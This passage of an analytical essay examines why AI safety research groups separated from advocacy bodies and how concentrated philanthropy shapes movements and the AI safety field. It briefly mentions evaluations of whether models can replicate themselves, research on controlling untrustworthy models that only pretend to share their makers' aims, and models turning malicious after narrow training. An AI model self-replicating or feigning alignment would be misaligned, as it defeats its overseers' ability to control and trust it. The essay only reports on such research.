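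METR did not begin as an advocacy group and, if anything, has moved a little closer to policy since the split. It has policy staff, has commented on a US government draft about managing AI risks, and advises the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control over AI. Researchers can do this work without calling it advocacy, and most of it probably doesn't count as lobbying under US tax law.

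### GovAI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also began with research. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, it succeeded two earlier research groups at Oxford and Yale.

GovAI said it was leaving Oxford because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It explained that the university would not let him hold both positions and that the center's status at Oxford depended on his appointment there. GovAI therefore became an independent nonprofit in June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

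GovAI's leaders had considered independence before. They expected much lower administrative costs and more freedom to expand, and most of the center's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The university's decision determined when GovAI left, but some of the people involved had probably wanted to leave anyway.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out that an employee of an AI company would help lead GovAI, which planned to study how governments could control such companies. A member of GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would take no part in the relevant decisions, and that no single group from industry, government or universities should have a majority on the board. The member added that GovAI's policy work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This was a sensible answer for a research center, but it also shows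 a drawback of separating research from advocacy, because a center that avoids judging regulation may leave out the question its readers most need answered.

GovAI's independence from Oxford was also incomplete. In its report on 2021, GovAI said the Centre for Effective Altruism had become its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides the legal home for a project. GovAI stayed in the same building as the Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe became president and Ben Garfinkel became acting director. The center had raised $3.8 million for the coming years and reported more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programs.

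GovAI used some of that flexibility to move toward policy. In 2021 it described its mission as building a global research community. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel gave the mission as "to help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI." The research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. GovAI also planned a larger presence in Washington. Dafoe's center began as part of a university and came to look more like a think tank, which is the opposite of what one would expect if every group were copying universities. DiMaggio and Powell could reply that it was copying a different model. GovAI also stayed open when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, another benefit of the departure that nobody mentioned at the time.

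### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The law's influence is clearest at the Center for AI Safety, although the evidence is indirect. The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself as a 501(c)(3) charity. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) that calls itself a nonpartisan advocacy organization. The Action Fund dates to July 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits.

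The Action Fund's public description doesn't explain why it is a separate body, but an obvious reason is that charities face limits on lobbying. The Action Fund has used its greater freedom to lobby. InfluenceWatch, which profiles political organizations, quotes the fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, thanking California senators for supporting an AI safety bill.

However, the limit on lobbying was probably not a problem at first. In 2023 the Action Fund had two employees and spent $139,139, not all of it on lobbying. Under the IRS's numerical test, a charity could spend that full amount on lobbying if it spent only about $761,000 a year on its exempt purposes, so a charity of modest size could have done the same work itself. The founders may have been planning for larger campaigns, since the Action Fund raised $718,870 in its first year, five times what it spent.

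A second organization can also address lawmakers in language that suits them while the charity keeps its own terms for researchers. Cause IQ's description of the Action Fund, which draws on the fund's early filings, gives its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, much like the charity's. The Action Fund's website now emphasizes American leadership in AI and threats to national security, and its priorities include making AI chips in the United States. Many members of Congress would find this language more familiar than talk of catastrophe.

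Research and advocacy are not strictly divided between the two bodies. The Action Fund's early plans included research on AI safety and policy, and the charity argues for safety standards. The separation is mainly financial, since only gifts to the charity are generally tax-deductible.

This kind of separation can make funding harder to trace. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but a 501(c)(4) can give money to a super PAC without revealing where it came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this practice. Its example from AI safety is Public First Action, not the Center for AI Safety's fund.

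### From the Effective Altruism Foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the only one of these research groups with a substantial history of public campaigning. It grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that worked on global health, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries. EAF also ran political campaigns. One of its ballot initiatives led the city of Zurich to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year and to take evidence of effectiveness into account.

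The research started early, however. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates the institute (FRI) to July 2013, when Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, wanted an organization to study future suffering. Its researchers wrote about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example in a war between powerful AI systems. FRI was a project of EAF, so campaigners and researchers worked in the same family of organizations for years.

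The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) first separated some of its research and advocacy in its work on animals. Its *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* announced that Sentience Politics would become an independent campaign group in Switzerland, while a new Sentience Institute would study which kinds of animal advocacy are effective. EAF considered both activities promising and thought they would do better separately. Sentience Politics later collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on banning factory farming.

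The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) then narrowed its own work. It handed off its community building in 2018, and by the end of 2019 its mission was to build a community of researchers and professionals working on s-risks. EAF's plans for 2020 partly explain the change. In response to feedback it had requested from others concerned with the long-term future, EAF had decided to "focus less on public moral advocacy" and more on research, which it considered more pressing anyway. It also moved from Berlin to London to be nearer other researchers.

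In 2019, EAF worked with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for writing about these subjects. Beckstead's guidelines encouraged other writers to mention the concerns of people worried about s-risks. EAF's own guidelines asked writers with pessimistic views of the future to express them with more nuance, consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and think about how readers might misunderstand them. EAF wanted to prevent anyone from taking its ideas as a reason for violence. It also expected the guidelines to attract more interest from major funders, and in that context mentioned a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. EAF's annual budget at the time was about $994,000.

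Some supporters were unhappy with the guidelines. In the comments on the plans, Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) staff defended the guidelines against the charge that they asked people to weaken their views, and argued that balanced arguments would persuade more readers. Participants also raised the possibility of having two organizations, with EAF studying s-risks and another group promoting ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering. Of the cases in this section, this one came closest to a split over principle.

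The grant probably did not cause the turn to research, which had begun earlier and built on six years of work at FRI. The hope of support more plausibly influenced how EAF wrote about its ideas, because EAF itself linked the two. EAF also gave up work with outcomes that anyone could check, such as whether Zurich had raised its aid budget. It planned to judge its new strategy by what it called "deliberately vague performance questions," and it admitted that it had published less research in 2019 than it intended.

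On March 6, 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name, which replaced both the EAF and the FRI brands. The staff had started with more than 600 ideas and wanted a name that would be respectable in academia. They left out the word "suffering" because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate it with direct charity or activism, but they kept it in the tagline and the mission statement.

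The new name was less academic in one respect, because it dropped the word "institute", a protected term in Britain that did not suit so small a group. The staff also thought "Foundational Research Institute" sounded confusing and grandiose, and it did not suggest that they made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. The change does not fit the idea that a group always tries to look as much like a university as it can.

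The group took its new name after most of its work had changed, and the legal separation came later still. The Center on Long-Term Risk moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* describes EAF as no longer active by 2025. The center now studies, among other things, why AI models trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes become malicious more generally. Its plans for 2026 also included developing "concrete, practical asks" for AI companies about how their systems should bargain, to keep disputes between AIs from ending in catastrophe. Such requests are a form of advocacy, even if only a few specialists read them.

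The organization that became the Center on Long-Term Risk moved from campaigning to research, but some of the advocacy continued in other organizations. Sentience Politics went on campaigning, and local groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the community work.

### What moved each organization to separate

The table gives the motive that best fits the evidence in each case. These are judgments, and several organizations had more than one motive.

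| Change | Origin of the organization | Stated reason | Most likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guttmacher Institute leaves Planned Parenthood, 1977–2010 | Research inside an advocacy and service organization | None | Credibility |
| ARC Evals becomes METR, 2023 | Research | End of an incubation period | Credibility, with little direct evidence |
| GovAI leaves Oxford, 2021 | Research | The university refused a dual appointment | Host institution; flexibility in raising and spending money helped |
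| Center for AI Safety gains an Action Fund, 2023 | A charity that mixes research and advocacy; the fund began as advocacy | None | Legal limits on lobbying |
| EAF and FRI become the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020 | Campaigns and research together | New strategy; a neutral name works better with academics | Credibility; funding may have influenced the language |

Disagreement does not appear as the main motive anywhere in the table. That is weak evidence that it was absent, because leaders who have quarreled have good reason not to mention it in a press release. Specialization is also missing from the table, although it was the main reason EAF gave for splitting Sentience Politics and MIRI gave for separating from CFAR. An organization may separate two kinds of work because one director cannot do both well.

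### How to test whether separation matters

A separate legal entity protects research only if the campaigners cannot stop it from being published. That depends partly on who appoints the board, whether the two organizations share a director, and who could cut off the money. The Guttmacher Institute had its own advisory council nine years before it was separately incorporated, so it may have gained much of its practical independence while it was still part of Planned Parenthood. A research group that is separately incorporated but shares its leaders and donors with an advocacy group could have much less independence.

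The best evidence of separation would be a published finding that damaged the related campaign. For the Center for AI Safety, this might be a study showing that a rule the Action Fund supported would not work. ARC Evals offers a partial example. While still part of ARC, it reported that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps toward replicating themselves. It warned that its methods were not yet robust, but someone campaigning for a halt would hardly have wanted this result. The report suggests that a project can publish reassuring results without being a separate corporation, but this was an easy test because ARC was a research organization with no campaign to protect.

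Separation might instead let advocates make demands without risking the researchers' reputation, but only if critics treat the two bodies as different. InfluenceWatch's profile of the Center for AI Safety quotes the Action Fund's counsel, and this suggests that a shared name makes the distinction easy to ignore. A better test would compare how often a bill's opponents attack research from an organization with a separate lobbying arm and from one that lobbies under its own name.

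Separation may also change only appearances. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff the same study under different publishers' names, one a campaign group and the other a neutrally named institute. If the staff trusted the institute more, the researchers could then tell them that it shared a director and its main donors with the campaign group. A sharp fall in trust would mean that the staff had taken the name as a sign of independence. If their trust hardly changed, a neutral name would benefit even an organization that had separated nothing else.

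## Funding dependence and what other movements show

A research group can have its own board and a neutral name and still get most of its money from one donor. *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, is the usual starting point for judging how much power this gives the donor. They used the term resource dependence for the power an outside body gains over an organization by supplying something it needs. This power is greater when the resource matters more to the organization, the supplier has more control over it, and there are fewer substitutes.

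A resource can matter to an organization because it is a large share of what the organization receives, or because the organization can't work without it. A laboratory may spend only 1% of its budget on electricity and still have to close when the power fails. Control over a resource means being able to decide who gets it and how they use it. A donor who has already handed over five years of unrestricted money has less control than one who gives the same amount but reviews every project. A charity that could replace a donor within a month has little reason to fear losing that donor.

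Funders can also depend on the groups they support. A foundation that wants research on an obscure subject may know of only one group able to do it, which makes its threat to withdraw funding less believable. But Wimpee (2021) writes in *Funding a Social Movement* that funders tend to have more knowledge, networks, prestige and political access than these groups, as well as more money.

### Two simple measures

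Funder concentration is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of an organization's income. Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. An organization with a single funder scores 1, and the score falls as the money comes from more funders in more equal amounts.

Runway after a withdrawal is the number of months an organization can keep operating at its current size after a funder leaves. It equals the organization's reserves divided by the monthly gap between its spending and its remaining income.

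Suppose an institute receives and spends $500,000 a month and has $3 million in reserve. In one version, a single donor provides 70% of its income and three others provide 10% each. In the other, five donors provide 20% each.

| | One donor at 70%, three at 10% | Five donors at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Funder concentration | 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 |
| Monthly income after the largest donor leaves | $150,000 | $400,000 |
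| Monthly gap | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Runway | $3 million ÷ $350,000 = 8.6 months | $3 million ÷ $100,000 = 30 months |

If replacing a donor takes a year, the institute with five equal donors can lose one and keep all its staff while it looks for another. The institute that gets 70% of its funding from one donor would have to start making cuts well before the year is over if that donor left, and its director is presumably aware of this when dealing with the donor.

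Both measures can be misleading. If all five donors follow the same adviser, they may leave together. The institute would then lose all its income and have a runway of six months, shorter than if it lost the 70% donor, even though its concentration score is still 0.20. Some of the reserves may also be restricted. If donors have earmarked $1 million of the $3 million for a particular project, the runway after the 70% donor leaves is 5.7 months. Neither measure shows how much control a donor has, since a donor with a large share may attach no conditions.

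### Command, selection, channeling and anticipation

A foundation that likes policy reports and dislikes street protests might find, five years after its first grants, that the groups it supports publish reports and hold no protests. Its money could have produced this result in several ways.

The foundation may have told a group to cancel a march or lose its grant. A command like this often leaves evidence, such as a letter, a contract clause or someone who remembers the phone call.

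Alternatively, the foundation may have looked for groups that already preferred reports. With this kind of selection, no group changes its mind, but the ones that agree with the foundation grow. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes something similar at the Ford Foundation in the late 1960s. Ford supported dozens of civil rights groups, but gave by far its largest grants to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). One of its program officers favored "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street."

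When funders repeat such choices, they shape a whole movement, an effect called channeling. Groups that write reports can hire, so people who want a career in the movement learn to write reports. Protest groups stay poor, and some close or start a research program. Channeling can even affect a group that has refused outside money. The California farmworkers' movement of the 1960s at first relied on monthly dues from fieldworkers. According to an essay Francis co-wrote for *The Forge*, its leader, Cesar Chavez, began to seek foundation grants when he worried that more moderate groups with grants would weaken the organizing agenda.

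A group can change its plans because it expects a funder to object. For example, a director might drop a march for fear that a foundation would object, without asking whether it would. If the director is wrong, the foundation has influenced the group without wanting to and may never find out.

Selection, channeling and anticipation look alike from outside. In all three cases, grants go to groups that do moderate work, and everyone involved can honestly say that the foundation never interfered, because nobody gave an order. Anticipation is hard to document because the best evidence would be a march that nobody proposed, and there would be no record of it.

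Even with good archives, historians can disagree about which of these happened. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used its money to tame the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and move it from black power to black capitalism. According to HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020), Karen Ferguson's *Top Down* (2013) explains the relationship less by straightforward co-optation than by a moderate liberal outlook that Ford and CORE shared.

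If a group was already writing reports before its first grant, selection is the most likely explanation. If it goes back to marching as soon as the grant ends, it was probably obeying the funder or trying not to offend it. A researcher could test for channeling by checking whether groups that applied and were refused came to resemble those that received grants.

### Did money tame the Black movement?

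The best-known statistical study of these questions is *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert. They extended data on Black protest that Doug McAdam had compiled from newspapers and combined it with figures on outside funding from the 1950s to 1980. They wanted to know whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funding had then co-opted or channeled it.

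According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, protest came before most of the outside money, and funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down. Inside Philanthropy reports Sean Dobson's estimate that four leading foundations gave civil rights groups $4 million in all, most of it after 1961. By then, the Montgomery bus boycott and the first wave of lunch-counter sit-ins were over. This timing is a problem for McCarthy and Zald's claim that outside resources determine whether movements rise or fall.

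Some money came early. Inside Philanthropy also names the Field Foundation as a main backer of the Highlander Folk School, a Tennessee center that by the 1950s was teaching activists how to organize. A small grant to train future leaders could matter more than a much larger one ten years later, and annual totals would not show this. Still, *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes a later study by Jenkins and Halcli, covering 1953 to 1990, which found foundation support to be "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism."

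Jenkins and Eckert also found that the money went mainly to moderate professional organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and pushed movement organizations toward moderation. But a few funders supported groups they knew to be militant, apparently to help them. The funding did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant black power agenda.

These results fit selection well. Funders chose moderate groups, which grew, while militant groups continued largely without their money. The threat of unrest may even have attracted the funding, since Herbert Haines found that moderates' income rose as other groups became more radical. The results are much weaker evidence about anticipation, because they rely on newspapers, which report protests that happened but not those a cautious director called off.

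### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Letters and minutes can show some of what newspapers miss. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis used the archives of the NAACP and its biggest funder in the 1920s to argue that the funder changed the NAACP's agenda, which she calls "movement capture." She expects funders to have the most influence when an organization is young and has few other sources of money, or when its finances are very unstable. These conditions resemble Pfeffer and Salancik's, although she derives her theory from economists' work on how companies capture their regulators.

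The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund, which Charles Garland started with a $1 million inheritance he did not want. Garland told its directors not to try to "control the policy" of the groups they supported. At the time, the NAACP regarded lynching and mob violence as the most urgent problem facing Black Americans. In 1922 and 1923, the fund gave the NAACP $3,365.50 to publicize a federal anti-lynching bill.

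In May 1929, with its assets shrinking, the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to design its own projects. That October one of its committees proposed spending up to $314,000 on an NAACP campaign for equal rights in schools, voting, railroads and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. By 1930 the plan had shrunk to $100,000 for lawsuits about schools, segregated railroad cars, juries and housing, and the board approved it by six votes to five. After the Depression reduced its assets, the fund released only $10,000 of a later $20,000 request. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new lawyer, decided in 1934 that this was enough for only one issue and chose education. The campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools.

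Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and counted the issues it discussed. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. She quotes letters from Walter White of the NAACP to Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer. Ernst was impatient for a revised proposal, and White offered to "give you what you want" if Ernst would say what it was. When White sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he added that he had "no pride of authorship."

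The letters are good evidence that the NAACP wrote its proposal to please the fund. They are weaker evidence that the fund chose education over lynching, because Ernst does not ask for this in the letters Francis quotes. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who also sat on the fund's board, guessed that Ernst wanted "legalistic" plans, which could have included more criminal cases. The minutes don't settle who chose the subject either, because once the NAACP had a grant for education lawsuits, its board would have discussed education more often in any case.

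According to Dan Ernst's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), the legal historian John Fabian Witt at first argued the opposite, that the NAACP's leaders had subtly steered the fund's money toward an agenda they already had. This is plausible because Johnson sat on the fund's board and helped write the 1929 proposal. But the joint committee overseeing the grant had three members from the fund and only two from the NAACP.

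Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, now finds the question of who captured whom less interesting and prefers to speak of "mutual remaking," because the fund brought unions and Black organizations into contact and both learned from it. He also points out that the directors disagreed among themselves. Communist directors and their allies opposed the NAACP grant and wanted to support groups that called for Black self-determination in the South. Treating the fund as a single actor with one agenda to impose is therefore misleading.

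The fund's records of its support for the NAACP end in 1941, yet the NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund continued to fight school segregation for many years. If they had worked on schools only to please the funder, they would have had little reason to continue. Their lawyers may have believed in the campaign from the start, or come to believe in it. But by then they also had experience and precedents in education law, which made it easier to continue than to switch to another issue. A temporary grant can therefore change an organization's agenda permanently, even if nobody is still trying to please the funder.

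### How foundations built a field around forest certification

The Garland Fund chose an existing organization and helped plan its work. Foundations can also create a new kind of work and draw a movement toward it. In *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), the sociologist Tim Bartley examined this process in forest certification, which uses labels to show buyers that wood comes from responsibly managed forests.

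Bartley argued that foundations coordinated their grants to build an organizational field, a set of organizations that deal with one another and recognize a common activity. Forest certification needed people to write standards, inspect forests and persuade companies to buy the wood. Once organizations existed to do this, environmental groups with different outlooks had a reason to support them. Even aggressive protests against retailers could help, because a company under pressure could respond by buying certified wood.

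In the case Bartley studied, protest continued but came to serve a market-based program that foundations had helped create. This suggests that funders can moderate a movement without withholding money from its radicals. An activist who wanted governments to ban certain kinds of logging might reasonably see the change as a loss, even if groups held as many demonstrations as before. A study that only counted protests, as one could with newspaper data, would miss it.

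It is still hard to know what would have happened without the foundations. Environmentalists were already frustrated by how slowly governments were moving to protect forests, and some would probably have tried to influence companies anyway.

### The costs of each source of money

Sources of income other than foundations also create dependence. Catherine Corrigall-Brown's review *Funding for Social Movements* (2016) compares money from supporters, foundations, governments and corporations. All four provide resources that movements need, but they can also push movements toward less contentious actions and more bureaucratic forms. The review describes continuing debates about how a group's relationship with its funder affects what the group can do, how this differs between settings, and whether the growth of corporate money helps or harms movements.

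Small donations from many supporters would give an organization a very low concentration score, but they are expensive to collect. Dana Fisher interviewed door-to-door canvassers, whom movement groups pay through outside companies to ask for donations, and concluded that this system exhausts idealistic young people and hurts the movements it is supposed to fund. Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman found a different problem in the John Birch Society, an American anticommunist group. Fundraising works best nationally but most action is local, and people who donate to a national office are not necessarily interested in local activism.

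More recent figures suggest that large donors still prefer other work to organizing. Grassroots organizing received a steady 3% of funding from 2011 to 2019, even as more donors spoke of its importance, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate*. Devex's *Should philanthropic organizations partner with social movements* reports that only 10% of the money from American grantmakers went to advocacy in 2021. These shares don't show why donors made these choices. The low share for advocacy may partly reflect that many foundations run hospitals' research programs or scholarship funds that have nothing to do with social movements.

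Donors' preference for expertise can also fail to produce the influence they want. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) says that philanthropies habitually seek gradual change by persuading elites, and argues that in the previous year appeals based on research had little effect on American policymakers and judges with firm ideological views. If so, a group that took up research to please its donors would have less influence over the people it hoped to persuade.

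However, restricted money does not always change what an organization does. Some scholars think US tax law pushes foundations toward funding lawsuits because it favors litigation over other tactics. Witt doubts this and compares a movement's tactics to the ingredients of a pie crust. If flour becomes cheaper, a baker who needs flour and butter in a fixed ratio will spend some of the savings on butter and make more pie. By this reasoning, the law changes the mix of tactics only if people see them as substitutes or disagree about the right mix.

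The same reasoning applies to a donor who pays only for research. Suppose the institute with the 70% donor wants to spend $400,000 a month on research and $100,000 on public campaigning. The donor's $350,000 must go to research, but the other donors' $150,000 can cover the remaining $50,000 of research and the whole campaign, so the restriction has no effect. If the donor's share rose to 90%, at least $450,000 would have to go to research, leaving no more than $50,000 for the campaign.

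## Who pays for AI safety work and what the money has changed

AI safety as a whole is close to the position of the hypothetical institute that gets 70% of its income from one donor. The field's largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### The largest donors

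Coefficient began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator where Karnofsky worked when he criticized the Singularity Institute. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The name Coefficient Giving reflected a plan to work with many donors instead of one. But most of the $7 billion that Coefficient had given away by September 2026 still came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

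Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety research, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

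The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller and distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, mostly for AI, which was more than the $10 million to $20 million it had planned. It estimated $20 million to $40 million for 2026, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

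Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes SFF's unusual way of choosing grants. Twelve outside "recommenders" estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. A recommender might think, for example, that the first $100,000 would let a group hire a badly needed researcher and that the next $100,000 would do half as much good. Tallinn, who provided the money, entered similar estimates of how far to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, participants revised their numbers after talking to one another, and Tallinn made the final adjustments.

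The round's recommenders, who included MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. Soares and Bourgon's group of six accounted for only $46,000 of that. A separate group of three, who were looking for projects that protect freedom, recommended almost all the rest. Still, in a field this small, the people who know enough to judge applications often work for the applicants.

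Governments pay for some of the work directly. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist. The grant was $160 million, more than Britain's initial £100 million at 2023 exchange rates.

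Some critics think this money has created public fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued that public distrust was manufactured. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documents hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors dominate. In 2025, Coefficient committed about ten times the total of SFF's round. But the donors' dominance doesn't show that they caused the public's worries. To test this, we would need to know how much of the money paid for persuasion and whether opinion changed where people saw the results. The biggest grants Coefficient describes are for research.

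### Bigger grants, and organizations that a funder helps create

These are the AI safety grants that Coefficient singled out in its 2026 update.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research at a new organization |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Expansion of its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data, tests of AI models and new work on the economics of AI |
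| An institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Redwood's case shows how quickly the amounts have changed. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant was for work on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and on models that only pretend to share their makers' aims. When Smith asked Berger whether organizations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said they clearly would not. Pfeffer and Salancik would rate a donor's power over such a group as very high, regardless of how the donor uses it.

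Coefficient also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, and Tsimerman's institute got its grant 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions save applicants months of waiting, and perhaps some of the rewriting that the NAACP did for the Garland Fund. The new process also means that two people can decide whether a new institute opens.

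Coefficient Giving's staff encourage groups they trust to ask for more money, including larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries. They also look for people, especially at AI companies, who could found new organizations. Coefficient writes that when it thinks an organization is missing, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it." Foundations did something similar in forest certification, the field Bartley studied.

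McCarthy and Zald expected accounts of what was wrong to expand to match the money available. Coefficient gives two reasons for its growth. It expects a wave of new donations and wants organizations to be large enough to use them well. It also cites the rapid progress of AI and the many experts who now expect transformative systems sooner. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is unclear from the larger budgets alone which mattered more. McCarthy and Zald's explanation would look much stronger if AI progress stalled while donations and grants kept growing.

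It is also unclear whether this money encourages bold research. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a researcher complained that job and funding incentives were both biased against ambitious projects. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied that ambition had probably worsened one popular line of work, the attempt to understand what happens inside models, because people should have been more careful in claiming progress. Tsimerman's grant suggests that Coefficient will fund an unusual idea if a famous mathematician proposes it, but it may not fund an equally unusual idea from someone less famous.

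### When donors left

The largest sudden loss of funding came from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism and opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. It aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other work. FTX went bankrupt in November. Beckstead and the other staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

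Grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a grant of $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to pay the bankrupt company about $27 million. To the creditors, this was stolen money that still belonged to them, even if it had gone to a good cause. A director who had hired people on the strength of a signed grant could lose even reserves already in the bank, a risk that is not included in a simple calculation of runway.

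Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but its own resources had shrunk too. It paused most new commitments in this area for about two months and then raised the standard a grant had to meet. Other funders made up part of the shortfall, according to the unsigned wiki page *Longtermist Funders*. The field kept growing, and METR and Apollo Research both opened in 2023. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month FTX failed, and the attention it attracted probably hid much of the damage. Without that attention, 2023 might have been a year of scarce funding, when Staggenborg's theory predicts that informal groups close first.

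In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, told Open Philanthropy that it would stop funding several small subjects while keeping its overall giving about the same. Grantees understood these to include the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and parts of the rationalist community around Less Wrong. Moskovitz explained in online comments that unusual causes took up the couple's attention and hurt their reputation, as well as costing money, and that they could defend only so many of them.

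Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong through the charity Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the damage went beyond the subjects on the list. He argued that when one funder is this large, people avoid anything that might embarrass it, including things it would have accepted. This kind of anticipation is hard to document in other movements. Habryka had lost funding and was not a neutral observer, but a grantee that had adapted to keep its funding would have had good reason not to say so.

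The work continued after the withdrawal. SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in 2025, of which $500,000 depended on matching gifts from others. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on wild animal welfare, said in an interview for *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Areas of work with a second donor were able to continue, which is some evidence that the number of donors matters more than the attitude of the largest one.

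The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after it ran out of money and could not find enough other donors. The Washington group, founded in 2023, had lobbied for a law requiring developers to get permits for the most powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations in a series of posts on Less Wrong that blamed the main grantmakers. He argued that they paid for a great deal of research on AI policy and very little advocacy, so good proposals had nobody to promote them. He also thought they had too little political experience to judge lobbying.

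In the 2025 tally of the field, advocacy groups had only about a sixth of the full-time jobs at non-technical organizations, which fits this complaint. But grantmakers could reply that turning down one lobbying group doesn't mean they object to funding lobbying in general. They may have doubted that Congress would ever pass such a bill, or that this team was the right one to promote it. They seldom publish their reasons for refusing anyone.

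Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that year help to separate these explanations. SFF recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies, and $289,000 for the affiliated research charity. Its three largest listed recommendations were for the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000), the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000) and MIRI. The AI Policy Institute conducts polls and presses for regulation, and the 2025 tally classed the other two as advocacy groups. The Center for AI Policy is not on SFF's list, but the list covers most rather than all of the round, and the center may have dropped out because it was closing. So at least one funder, Tallinn, was willing to pay for advocacy in the year the center closed. Green-Lowe's accusation is more plausible for Coefficient, whose highlighted grants are nearly all for research, although its update also mentions hiring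 someone to lead its policy work in Washington.

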